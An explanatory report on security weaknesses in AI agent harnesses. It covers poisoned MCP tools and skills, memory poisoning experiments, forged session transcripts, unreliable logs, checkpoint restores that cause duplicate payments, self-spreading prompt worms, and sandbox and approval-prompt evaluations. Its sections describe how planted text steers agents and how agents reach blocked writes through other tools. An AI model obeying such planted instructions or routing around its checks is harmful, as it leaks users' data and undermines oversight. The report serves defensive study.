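Kraishan's result of zero and the 22 per cent can both be true, because poisoned descriptions can be common among flagged servers and still be rare overall. His scanner also detected only obvious wording, and it recovered tool definitions from 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories he had downloaded. Poisoning like that in the 2025 demonstration seems rare in the public registry, but the scan could have missed subtler versions.

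### Ordinary software flaws

Harnesses and extensions also contain ordinary programming errors, which an attacker can exploit without deceiving the model. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 100 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) by May 2026, about six months after its release. Five were critical and 41 were high-severity.

The total partly reflects how many people were examining a popular new project, and it does not measure how many users were running a vulnerable version. But at that rate of discovery, anyone who delayed updates for a few months was probably running software with publicly known flaws.

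OX Security claims to have found a more basic fault in MCP. A harness can start a tool server on the user's own machine by running a command, then exchange messages with it over STDIO, a program's standard input and output. OX says a design choice in how MCP handles this lets attackers run their own commands and take full control. The company says its research led to more than thirty disclosures and more than ten CVEs. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was "by design", as did LangChain and FastMCP, two other developers of MCP software.

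Starting a local program is a legitimate part of the protocol, so the protocol's developers can reasonably argue that each application should control which commands it runs. The CVEs suggest that many applications did not. A safer default in the shared software would protect more users than asking every application's developers to add the same check. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* repeats OX's estimate that 200,000 servers could be at risk, which is not a count of actual break-ins.

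The most common serious weakness that Kraishan found was much simpler. His scanner flagged 9.6 per cent of tool servers for accepting connections too freely, for example without requiring a login. He lowered the estimate to 6.8 per cent after checking a sample by hand. The same check cut the estimate for command injection, in which outside input ends up as part of a command, from 1.06 to 0.18 per cent, because only 7 of 42 findings were real. Raw scanner counts from other studies may be equally inflated.

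Flaws can also come from other packages that an extension uses. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared such dependencies, and 99 per cent of those did not specify an exact version for at least one. If an attacker takes over one of these packages and publishes a new release, the skill may install it even if the skill's author has changed nothing. Flaws may also be hard to report. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes an MCP ecosystem where many packages have a single author and there is no standard channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

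### Signatures, pinned versions, manifests and review

A digital signature lets a computer check that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Li and colleagues report that agents install skills without signatures. Requiring signatures would stop an outsider from altering a skill in transit or issuing an update without the developer's key. If marketplaces also verified who held each key, a banned publisher would find it harder to return under a new name.

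A signature covers whatever the publisher wrote, including any harmful instructions. If a skill tells the model to send private files to a stranger, a valid signature proves only that the instruction came from the publisher. The signature also does not cover text that the skill fetches later. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, notes that once a compromised component enters the supply chain, other software can run it correctly and still produce an unsafe result.

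Pinning guards against later changes to an extension. The harness stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the extension's exact contents, and asks the user again if the contents no longer match. Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions as well as code. Kraishan suggests that a harness also record the host of each remote server and warn the user if that host changes. He also suggests that the registry keep a history of tool definitions, so that a harness could show exactly what had changed.

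Pinning a tool's description gives no protection if the publisher changes the code behind it on its own computer. In OX's survey, 67 per cent of the flagged MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled. Pinning also fails if the first version is already harmful, as it was for 82 per cent of the flagged servers. Pinning delays security fixes too, so someone has to review updates promptly.

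#### Permission manifests

A permission manifest lists what an extension may do. The skill format has a similar-looking field where an author can name the tools a skill uses, but Pandey and colleagues explain that this field grants permission instead of restricting it. In at least one major agent, naming a tool removes its approval prompt and leaves every other tool available.

Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59 per cent of those understated what the skill could do. Skill authors lose nothing by leaving a permission out, whereas phone app developers tend to request more access than they need because the phone blocks anything they have not requested.

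A manifest becomes useful when a sandbox or another check outside the model enforces it. A weather skill without access to mail could not leak the mailbox, whatever its instructions were. The manifest has to be specific, though, because permission to use the shell covers most other permissions too, and half of the skills in the study showed signs of being able to run shell commands. Even with a precise manifest, a skill can misuse the permissions it needs, for example by sending email to the wrong person.

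#### Marketplace review

After the February campaign, ClawHub began checking every skill with VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process. ClawHub computes a hash of the skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, a language model analyses the files. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily in case a clean one has changed.

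This removes known malware with little effort, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available on ClawHub between February and May 2026. Two used the same kind of false prerequisite as the February campaign, and one of those had passed the scan. A third contained a file too large for the scanners to process, which a marketplace could prevent by refusing files it cannot scan. The other two contained no conventional malware. One was the financial adviser with paid links, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it checked, so we cannot calculate from these cases how often the scanners miss malicious skills.

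A review that checks only for malice will approve skills that are dangerous but not malicious. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 skills as highly or critically exposed, meaning that a skill could reach a lot if something went wrong, and four in five of these showed no malicious intent. An attacker who controls a web page or an email might still be able to misuse such a skill, so reviewers also need to ask whether a skill's purpose justifies its access.

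## Stored memory, logs and sub-agents

Uninstalling a malicious skill may not undo what it did. Li and colleagues found no mechanism that removes the notes and settings a skill has written, so these stay on the machine. An attack that arrives in an email or a web page can leave similar traces. If the attacker's text gets into a file that the harness loads again later, one successful attack can influence many sessions.

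### Notes that return as instructions

Coding agents keep their notes in ordinary text files, some in the project folder and some in a user-level folder that applies to every project. An attacker's sentence can pass through such a file in four steps:

1. The controller reads an email which falsely claims that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address.
2. The model outputs a tool call that saves this as a preference, and the harness writes it to the notes file.
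3. At the start of a later session, the harness loads the file into the context window.
4. The model reads the preference without the email it came from, so nothing marks it as a stranger's claim.

In scripted tests, text written to a notes file reappeared in the model's input at the next session in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A user-level note appeared in every project.

Deleting the file did not remove the text, because the harness had already copied it into the session's saved transcript. There may be more copies in backups, summaries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a search system computes from text to find passages with similar meanings. Nothing in these products tracks the copies, so a user who deletes a planted note may bring it back by resuming an old session.

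The missing protection is provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from. If each note listed its source email or page, the harness could refuse to save notes based on content from strangers, or delete everything that came from one malicious message.

### From a planted memory to an action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a document can plant a false memory that an assistant later acts on. The attacker could change only the document and had no access to the stored memories or to later conversations. For the attack to succeed, the assistant had to store the false memory, retrieve it in a new conversation and then behave as the attacker intended.

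The researchers made 700 tests by combining news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with attackers' goals. In 500 tests the goal was to change what the assistant said, for example by making it favour a brand, and in the other 200 it was to change its actions, such as where it uploads files. One model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the ones that failed, until a template worked across many documents.

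The table shows the results of the action tests in which the later request was on a topic related to the false memory. In the first column, the model itself decided what to save by calling a memory tool.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it, once stored | Acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
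| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage, so the chance that the whole attack works is roughly the product of the three. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is about 4 per cent. For related requests, the researchers reported end-to-end rates of 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for actions and 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for conversation. For unrelated requests, the rates never exceeded 5 per cent.

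The models differ mainly at the first stage, when a false memory is stored. Once it was stored, even the most resistant model acted on it in most of the related cases, so a developer gains most by controlling what gets stored. The harness also affects storage. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory about conversation in a harness like its vendor's own, and fewer in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

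The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but gives little indication of how often a new attack would succeed.

High attack success rates reported in this field need checking. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) observes that an earlier claim of over 95 per cent success at planting memories came largely from idealised settings. However, there is some evidence that such attacks happen in practice. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers that describes people planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit.

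#### What happens over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the attacker's text for longer. They added it to a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in new sessions. They ran 155 such sequences with five memory systems.

In the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session 15 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 per cent.

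The attack required a system to return the text in later tasks as well as store it. A system called Graphiti stored the untuned text in 98 per cent of sequences but returned it in only 33 per cent of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about how things are related, not the original passage.

When an agent acts on a planted note, the record of that session also goes into memory, which creates a second entry with the same instruction. With the tuned text, 37 to 63 per cent of the tasks that retrieved any of the attacker's text retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry would not have protected those tasks.

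Most of these tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks served the attacker's goal, and with the Letta system none did. But a low rate can add up over many tasks, and with the Memora system at least one task served the attacker's goal in 45 per cent of these longer sequences.

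#### Where notes come from and where they go

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that planted memories changed between 55 and 67 per cent of their responses as the attacker intended. Notes from tool results and other agents did more damage than notes from the user's own input. Outsiders can also reach tool results and other agents more easily than they can reach the user's input.

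The risk also depends on where the harness loads stored notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another general-purpose agent, and found Hermes much more vulnerable. Hermes puts all its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so every planted note reaches the model, even if the task doesn't call for it.

#### Defences for memory

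Pulipaka and colleagues added rules to the system prompt that told the model not to save memories when text in outside documents prompted it to. An optimised version of these rules reduced such storage to zero on Claude and Gemini. Kimi K2.6 still stored memories in 6.2 per cent of the conversation tests, and an attack tuned against the rules raised the rate back to 64.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues recommend that the harness, rather than the model, review notes before saving them, record their provenance, load each note only for the tasks it concerns, and delete any copies along with the original. Having to approve every note would soon annoy users. A harness could require approval only for notes written after the model has read outside content, though for a mail assistant that would be most of them.

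### Saved sessions

A harness can also resume an earlier session by loading its transcript. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved transcripts and then resumed the sessions. All three coding agents loaded the forged record as a user message in eight of eight runs each. When the record was in the wrong format, they ignored it in six of six runs each. The harnesses checked a record's format but not who had written it.

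An attacker who can forge a record is in a stronger position than one who plants a web page. Training a model to give tool results less authority does not protect against a forged record, because the record is marked as coming from the user.

Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not call the behaviour an exploit. An outsider with that access can already do a lot of harm. But a controller also has write access. In the mode that skips approvals, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts, so an attacker who steers one of them once might use the transcript to keep control. The experiment showed that the forged message reaches the model but did not test whether the model obeys it.

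None of the three agents carried over the permission mode when resuming a session, which is the safer choice. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task, but the task did not run during the test.

A harness could detect forged transcripts by storing each transcript with a keyed checksum, which only the holder of a secret key can compute. The key would have to be stored where the controller's tools cannot read it. Otherwise, an attacker who steers the controller could compute a valid checksum for a forged transcript.

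### Logs as evidence

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the controller did and why. The transcript is usually the only record, and whoever steered the controller could also have used its tools to remove the evidence.

Even an unedited transcript may be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. It also found gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, some records had this or a similar gap, but each looked complete.

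A common remedy is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to a harness and made the harness leave out replies or invent sentences as it wrote the record. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs, because it can detect only changes made after the harness writes an entry.

Careful reading did not solve the problem either. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people to tell the altered records from untouched ones. The model that did this best flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the untouched ones. The people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the untouched ones.

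The researchers could detect alterations by keeping a second record. Their test environment separately logged the messages between harness and model and the programs that ran, and fixed rules compared the two records. In the strictest test, where the researchers had settled the rules before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

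An operator can send a copy of every model message and tool call to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let the sender change old ones. The log has to be outside the controller's reach, for example on another machine under a different account. It also needs restricted access, because it will contain the private data that passes through the controller. The added delay can be small. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record.

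#### Finding the cause

A complete log shows what happened, but an investigator also wants to know which document or message led to a harmful action. Current methods are poor at this task, called attribution. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

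Dai and colleagues' model readers did much better on a different question, naming the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. Their job was easier, however, because they were looking for a fault in a program and had the output of a failing test and the final code changes to help them.

Li and colleagues want each logged action to carry a link to the input that caused it. A harness can partly supply this by recording everything in the context window when the model made the call. This record narrows down the possible causes, but it cannot prove which passage caused the action, because the model computes each action from the whole sequence at once.

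### Undoing what a controller did

Many harnesses save checkpoints so a user can return to an earlier state after a mistake. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such systems and sorted them by what they restore.

| Checkpoint covers | Restores | Does not restore | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Conversation, progress through the task, pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services | LangGraph, CrewAI |
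| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services | Cline, Hermes |
| Whole sandbox | Files, memory and running programs | Outside services | E2B |

Going back to a checkpoint cannot recall a sent email or reverse a payment, and it may not undo every local change. According to Claude Code's documentation, which Li and colleagues cite, its checkpoints do not undo changes made through the shell or most edits by sub-agents. An attacker's changes may therefore remain on the disk after the user goes back to a checkpoint.

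Restoring only part of an agent's state can create a new security problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that the scan passed. If the user then restores the old files but keeps the conversation, the malware returns, but the agent still has a record of the passed scan. This can happen in Cline, which lets users restore files and conversation separately. Wu and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, causing a skipped malware check, unauthorised mail forwarding and a double payment.

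#### Payments and approvals

The double payment happens because a model may generate a new reference number for the same request after a restore, so the bank treats it as a second payment. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the original number again, so the bank can recognise the repeat.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. An attacker who controls another service in the same task could deliberately cause a restore by making the agent crash after it has paid.

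A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In a small test, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a check between the harness and its tools that records every irreversible action. If the agent repeats an action after a restore, the check returns the earlier result instead of performing the action again. If the new request differs in substance, the check prompts for a decision. They have not built it, and the language model it would use to compare requests could make mistakes. A simpler precaution for payments is to have the harness create the reference number itself and store it where a restore will not erase it.

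Li and colleagues put this problem and the lack of trustworthy logs at the top of their list of missing protections. They recommend that the harness record each step before running it, as databases do, so that it can undo reversible steps. The only reliable time to intervene in an irreversible action is before it happens.

### Sub-agents

A controller could give a sub-agent fewer permissions than it has itself. For example, a sub-agent that only searches a code base does not need to write files. Li and colleagues tested whether this restriction happens by default, using the three coding agents in three permission modes each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Splitting a task among sub-agents therefore gave no such protection, because an attacker who steered any one of them would have had the parent's file access.

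#### Who sent a message

When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent model with a label naming the sender. A report may contain text from a web page, and that text may include a false label. The three products handled this differently:

- Claude Code indented every line of the report and rewrote the false label.
- Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a data format that kept the false label inside the quoted text.
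- Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, and nothing distinguished the false label from a real one.

The first two methods take little effort and are worth copying, but they protect only the label. In their role-confusion experiments, Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of a passage largely from its style, so a report that reads like a user's request may still influence the parent model even when it is labeled correctly. Li and colleagues did not test whether the false label changed the model's behavior.

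#### Shared files

Sub-agents working at the same time can also overwrite one another's changes. Of the three products, only Claude Code's own file-writing tool blocked edits based on an outdated copy of a file. The other two products' tools allowed them, as did the shell in all three. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the other party's change survived because the model read the file again or added its text at the end. Li and colleagues stress that the model's habits made up for the missing check, as they did when the agents ignored a false date in a note. These habits help prevent accidents, but they could change with the next model, and an attacker may be able to override them.

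#### Stopping a task

Someone who notices an attack may fail to stop it. In Claude Code, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the list, but the program that the task had started kept running. The task's identifier referred to the shell that had launched the program, not the program itself. Gemini CLI used the same kind of identifier and had no tool for stopping background tasks. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly. Each result was the same in all five runs.

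A false report of success is worse than an error message, because the user stops looking. A harness should stop the program and everything it started, then confirm with the operating system that they have ended. Until products do this reliably, a user who suspects an attack should check the computer's own list of running programs, or shut down the container or machine running the controller.

### Prompts that spread by themselves

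A planted instruction can also make the model pass it on. If the model copies it into an email or shared document that another controller reads, the instruction can spread like a computer worm, without further work by the attacker. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Morris II, a prompt that made applications built on language models reproduce it in their output. Later work on an attack called Prompt Infection showed similar spread between models that exchange messages directly.

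In newer demonstrations, the attack persists across sessions. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message leads an agent to write the attacker's instruction into a start-up file that the harness loads into the system prompt at every session. The agent then adds the instruction to its replies in shared channels, where other agents read it. If its first attempt to infect another agent fails, it can continue the conversation and try again. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through such files without human action.

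An outbreak of such a worm grows only if each infected controller infects more than one other on average. That average is *k* × *p*, where *k* is the number of new controllers an infected controller reaches and *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 2 per cent, each infected controller would have to reach more than 50 others. An assistant that posts in large group channels could reach that many, but a coding agent that talks only to its user could not. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but not that an outbreak among ordinary users is likely.

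The most important defence is to stop the controller from changing its own start-up files without approval. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could edit their own settings files when approvals were off, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode that approves file edits automatically.

### Token use and the bill

An attacker can also do damage by keeping a controller busy. Li and colleagues found no token limit in the agents they studied, so a task that never finishes can crowd out the user's other work and run up a bill.

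The cost can rise faster than the length of the task suggests, because the harness sends the model the whole message list on every pass. If each pass adds *m* tokens, then *n* passes make the model read this many in total:

```
m × n × (n + 1) / 2
```

If each pass adds 2,000 new tokens, 100 passes produce a conversation of only 200,000 tokens but use 10.1 million in total, before any discount for repeated text. Sub-agents add their own loops, and the researchers found no limit on how many levels of sub-agents a task may create. Safety checks also use tokens. When Claude Code used a second model to approve actions, each check took between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens, compared with about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

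A cap on the whole account limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the allowance stops every other task that depends on it. A separate budget for each task addresses both problems. The harness would count the tokens used by the task and all its sub-agents, and stop them all when the budget runs out. Ordinary code can enforce this without relying on the model's judgement, but someone has to set the budget high enough for legitimate tasks to finish.

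## Permission checks, approval prompts and sandboxes

A token budget works because ordinary code enforces it, whatever the model outputs. Li and colleagues examined which other defences have that property. They graded eleven against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, including these:

| Defence | Runs on every access | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
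| Spotlighting (labels on untrusted text) | No | No | No |
| Training, such as SecAlign | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools a task may use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policies that code enforces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in the prompt meet none of the three requirements, because they work only if the model follows them. Checks outside the model can meet all three, but only for the routes they cover.

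The grades describe designs, and a product can implement a good design badly. Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson also wanted the mechanism itself to be small enough to analyse completely. Li and colleagues cite seL4, a small kernel that its developers have proved correct, as evidence that this is possible. The kernels of Windows, macOS and Linux, which enforce most sandboxes, are far too large for such a proof.

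### Checks inside a single tool

Many harnesses put their limits inside individual tools. For example, the file tool in Gemini CLI blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals. But a limit in one tool does not apply to the others. When Li and colleagues ran Gemini CLI with a real model and no attacker, the agent used a different tool to complete the forbidden write in all five runs. In four of them, the file tool had already blocked the write.

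Network limits had the same gap. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but other tools in the same products did not. The agent reached an internal test host in all five runs on Codex CLI, which has no built-in web tool, in one of five on Gemini CLI and in none on Claude Code. Claude Code's agent never tried to reach the host, so its result doesn't show whether the product would have blocked the attempt. A buyer who only watches the product's behaviour could easily conclude that it enforces a limit.

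A limit on the whole process closes this gap, because the kernel applies it to every program the harness starts. Codex CLI has such a limit in its default mode and in the mode that approves file edits automatically.

Checks inside a tool are still necessary for some rules. A kernel can block a connection to a mail server, but it has no information about who will receive a message. Only the mail tool or the mail service can enforce a list of permitted recipients. A check in the tool works only if no other program the controller can run has access to the account's login details.

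### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the harness before a tool call and shows the user the proposed action, such as a shell command. The user can allow it, refuse it or tell the harness not to ask again. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Pausing for approval is a sound check because the harness waits regardless of what the model outputs. The weak point is the user's decision, since a prompt usually shows the command but not the web page or email that led to it. Li and colleagues also note that a single grant of permission keeps applying to later actions, which may include actions caused by an attacker's text.

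Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62 per cent of users have turned approvals off at some point or told the product to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

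Anthropic also tested people's attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The share who refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

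The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also used the study to justify removing most prompts from its product. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6 per cent, but weaker reasons to doubt the decline, because the environment was equally artificial early and late in a session.

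Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action whenever the approving model failed to give a usable answer, though this took up to three minutes. An approving model reads text that the agent or an attacker may have influenced, so it can reduce risk but can't guarantee that every dangerous action is blocked.

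People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, although they may reject some for being poor rather than dangerous. A developer could therefore reserve prompts for rare, hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments or messages to new recipients, and show each action's full arguments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

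### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox applies fixed limits without asking the user about each action. On Linux, for example, namespaces give a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, and control groups cap the memory and processor time those processes can use.

| Limit | What the system enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Programs can open only listed folders, some of them read-only | The agent damages or leaks files that its task requires |
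| Processes | Programs cannot see or alter processes outside the sandbox | Programs inside the same sandbox interfere with one another |
| Network | Programs can connect only to listed addresses | Data leaves through a permitted service |

Li and colleagues found that in all three coding agents, one process could read another's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. A sandbox around the whole agent does not prevent this, because it does not separate the processes inside it.

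Sandboxes differ in strength. A process sandbox starts quickly but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host with help from the processor. This gives stronger separation but uses more memory and takes longer to start. A micro-VM is a stripped-down virtual machine that uses less memory and starts faster than a full one.

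None of these limits can distinguish an email the user wanted from one an attacker caused. If a task requires mail, the sandbox has to allow connections to the mail service, and a message that leaks a contract uses the same connection as any other. In the Gemini calendar attack, the data went into a calendar entry through the user's own account, so a sandbox on the user's computer would not have stopped it.

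When Microsoft announced its new sandbox framework in June 2026, a columnist at the technology site Hackaday questioned how much limiting the local process would help, because agents typically hold login tokens for a user's mail, cloud services and code. The column still called limits on local files "great and important".

### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such protections work in OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They installed each assistant in its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test, so nothing carried over from one attack to the next.

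The researchers judged the results using a monitor attached to the host's kernel, rather than relying on the assistants' replies. The monitor recorded events such as file writes and network connections, and followed any programs an assistant started, including those in containers.

Each attack was tried up to three times and counted as successful if any attempt reached its goal. In eleven of the sixteen attacks, the attacker could already send the assistant messages. In the other five, the attacker supplied a skill. The table gives the number of successful attacks. Where some attacks did not apply, it also gives the number that did.

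| Protection tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protection of the host, credentials and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
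| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11** |

Every attack succeeded against OpenClaw, even though its developers had published a formal threat model. Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between the documented security plans and the code. For instance, OpenClaw's audit feature detected one kind of dangerous code only when it was laid out in a particular way.

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot. But four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, often because it lacked the targeted feature, so it failed a larger share of the applicable tests than Nanobot did. Nanobot blocked all five attacks on the host with a sandbox that works only on Linux and is off by default. The researchers turned it on because the project recommends it, but a default installation doesn't have this protection.

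NemoClaw, which puts a sandbox around the existing assistant OpenClaw, stopped five attacks that had worked on OpenClaw alone. Four of these targeted OpenClaw's program code, environment variables, stored credentials and settings, and the fifth made it fetch an arbitrary web address. The sandbox failed to protect the system prompt, which the researchers attribute to a small mistake. All seven attacks on commands, users, skills and memory still worked because they took place inside the sandbox.

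Two attacks succeeded against all four assistants, none of which had any protection against them. In one, a user obtained another user's private data, which is a risk wherever a family or team shares an assistant. In the other, the assistant sent a message to someone who had not contacted it. NemoClaw filtered web addresses, but its filter had to allow the messaging service, so it did not block the unauthorised message.

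#### How far the results apply

Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings, reasoning that ordinary users would do the same. An expert could configure some of the assistants more strictly. They tested versions from the spring of 2026, and each assistant used only one messaging channel. They reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have fixed some since.

The main tests also used a single model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers repeated them on two of the assistants with other models, and the number of successful attacks changed as follows:

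| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has little effect on a substantial part of the attacks. This fits IronClaw, where only the theft of another user's secret succeeded with Qwen3.5-122B but failed with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, the agent read the secret but blacked it out in its reply. The conclusion fits OpenClaw less well, because eleven of the sixteen attacks failed there with GPT-5.5, including the unauthorised message.

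The researchers did not rework the failed attacks on OpenClaw, partly to save money, so a persistent attacker might succeed with some of them. They also treat the model as untrusted, so a refusal does not count as protection, because nothing would stop the action if the model complied. But the counts for OpenClaw in the main test overstate how easily the same attacks would work against someone using a stronger model.

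### Sandboxes in current products

Several products now come with a sandbox. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes two of them. Codex CLI uses restrictions built into the host, Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, runs in a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of permitted network addresses.

The software company Docker offers micro-VMs for agents. According to its documentation, the agent has full control inside the virtual machine, including administrator rights, but can reach only what the user shares with it. By default, that includes the current project folder, which the agent can edit directly, so the virtual machine doesn't protect the project itself. If an attacker causes the agent to write harmful code there, the code may run with the user's own permissions when they later use the project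 outside the sandbox.

#### Microsoft Execution Containers

In Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the company introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network access an agent needs, and the operating system enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container:

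| Container | How it separates the agent | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on what a program can reach, on Windows, macOS or Linux | Running code that a model has just written |
| Session | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in graphical programs |
| WSL | A Linux environment within Windows | Linux development tools |
| Micro-VM (experimental) | Hardware virtualization | Higher-risk work |

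Even with file limits, an agent that shares the user's desktop could read the clipboard or send false keystrokes to another program. The separate desktop addresses this problem.

A policy that is too strict stops the agent from finishing its work, so MXC has three modes to help developers adjust the policy. Enforcement mode blocks any action outside the policy. Learning mode blocks these actions and records them. Permissive mode only records them, so MXC does not protect a company that leaves an agent in this mode, though other Windows protections still apply.

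Microsoft warned on the project page in June that some of the preview's policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, the preview could not yet filter connections by host or deny access to particular paths.

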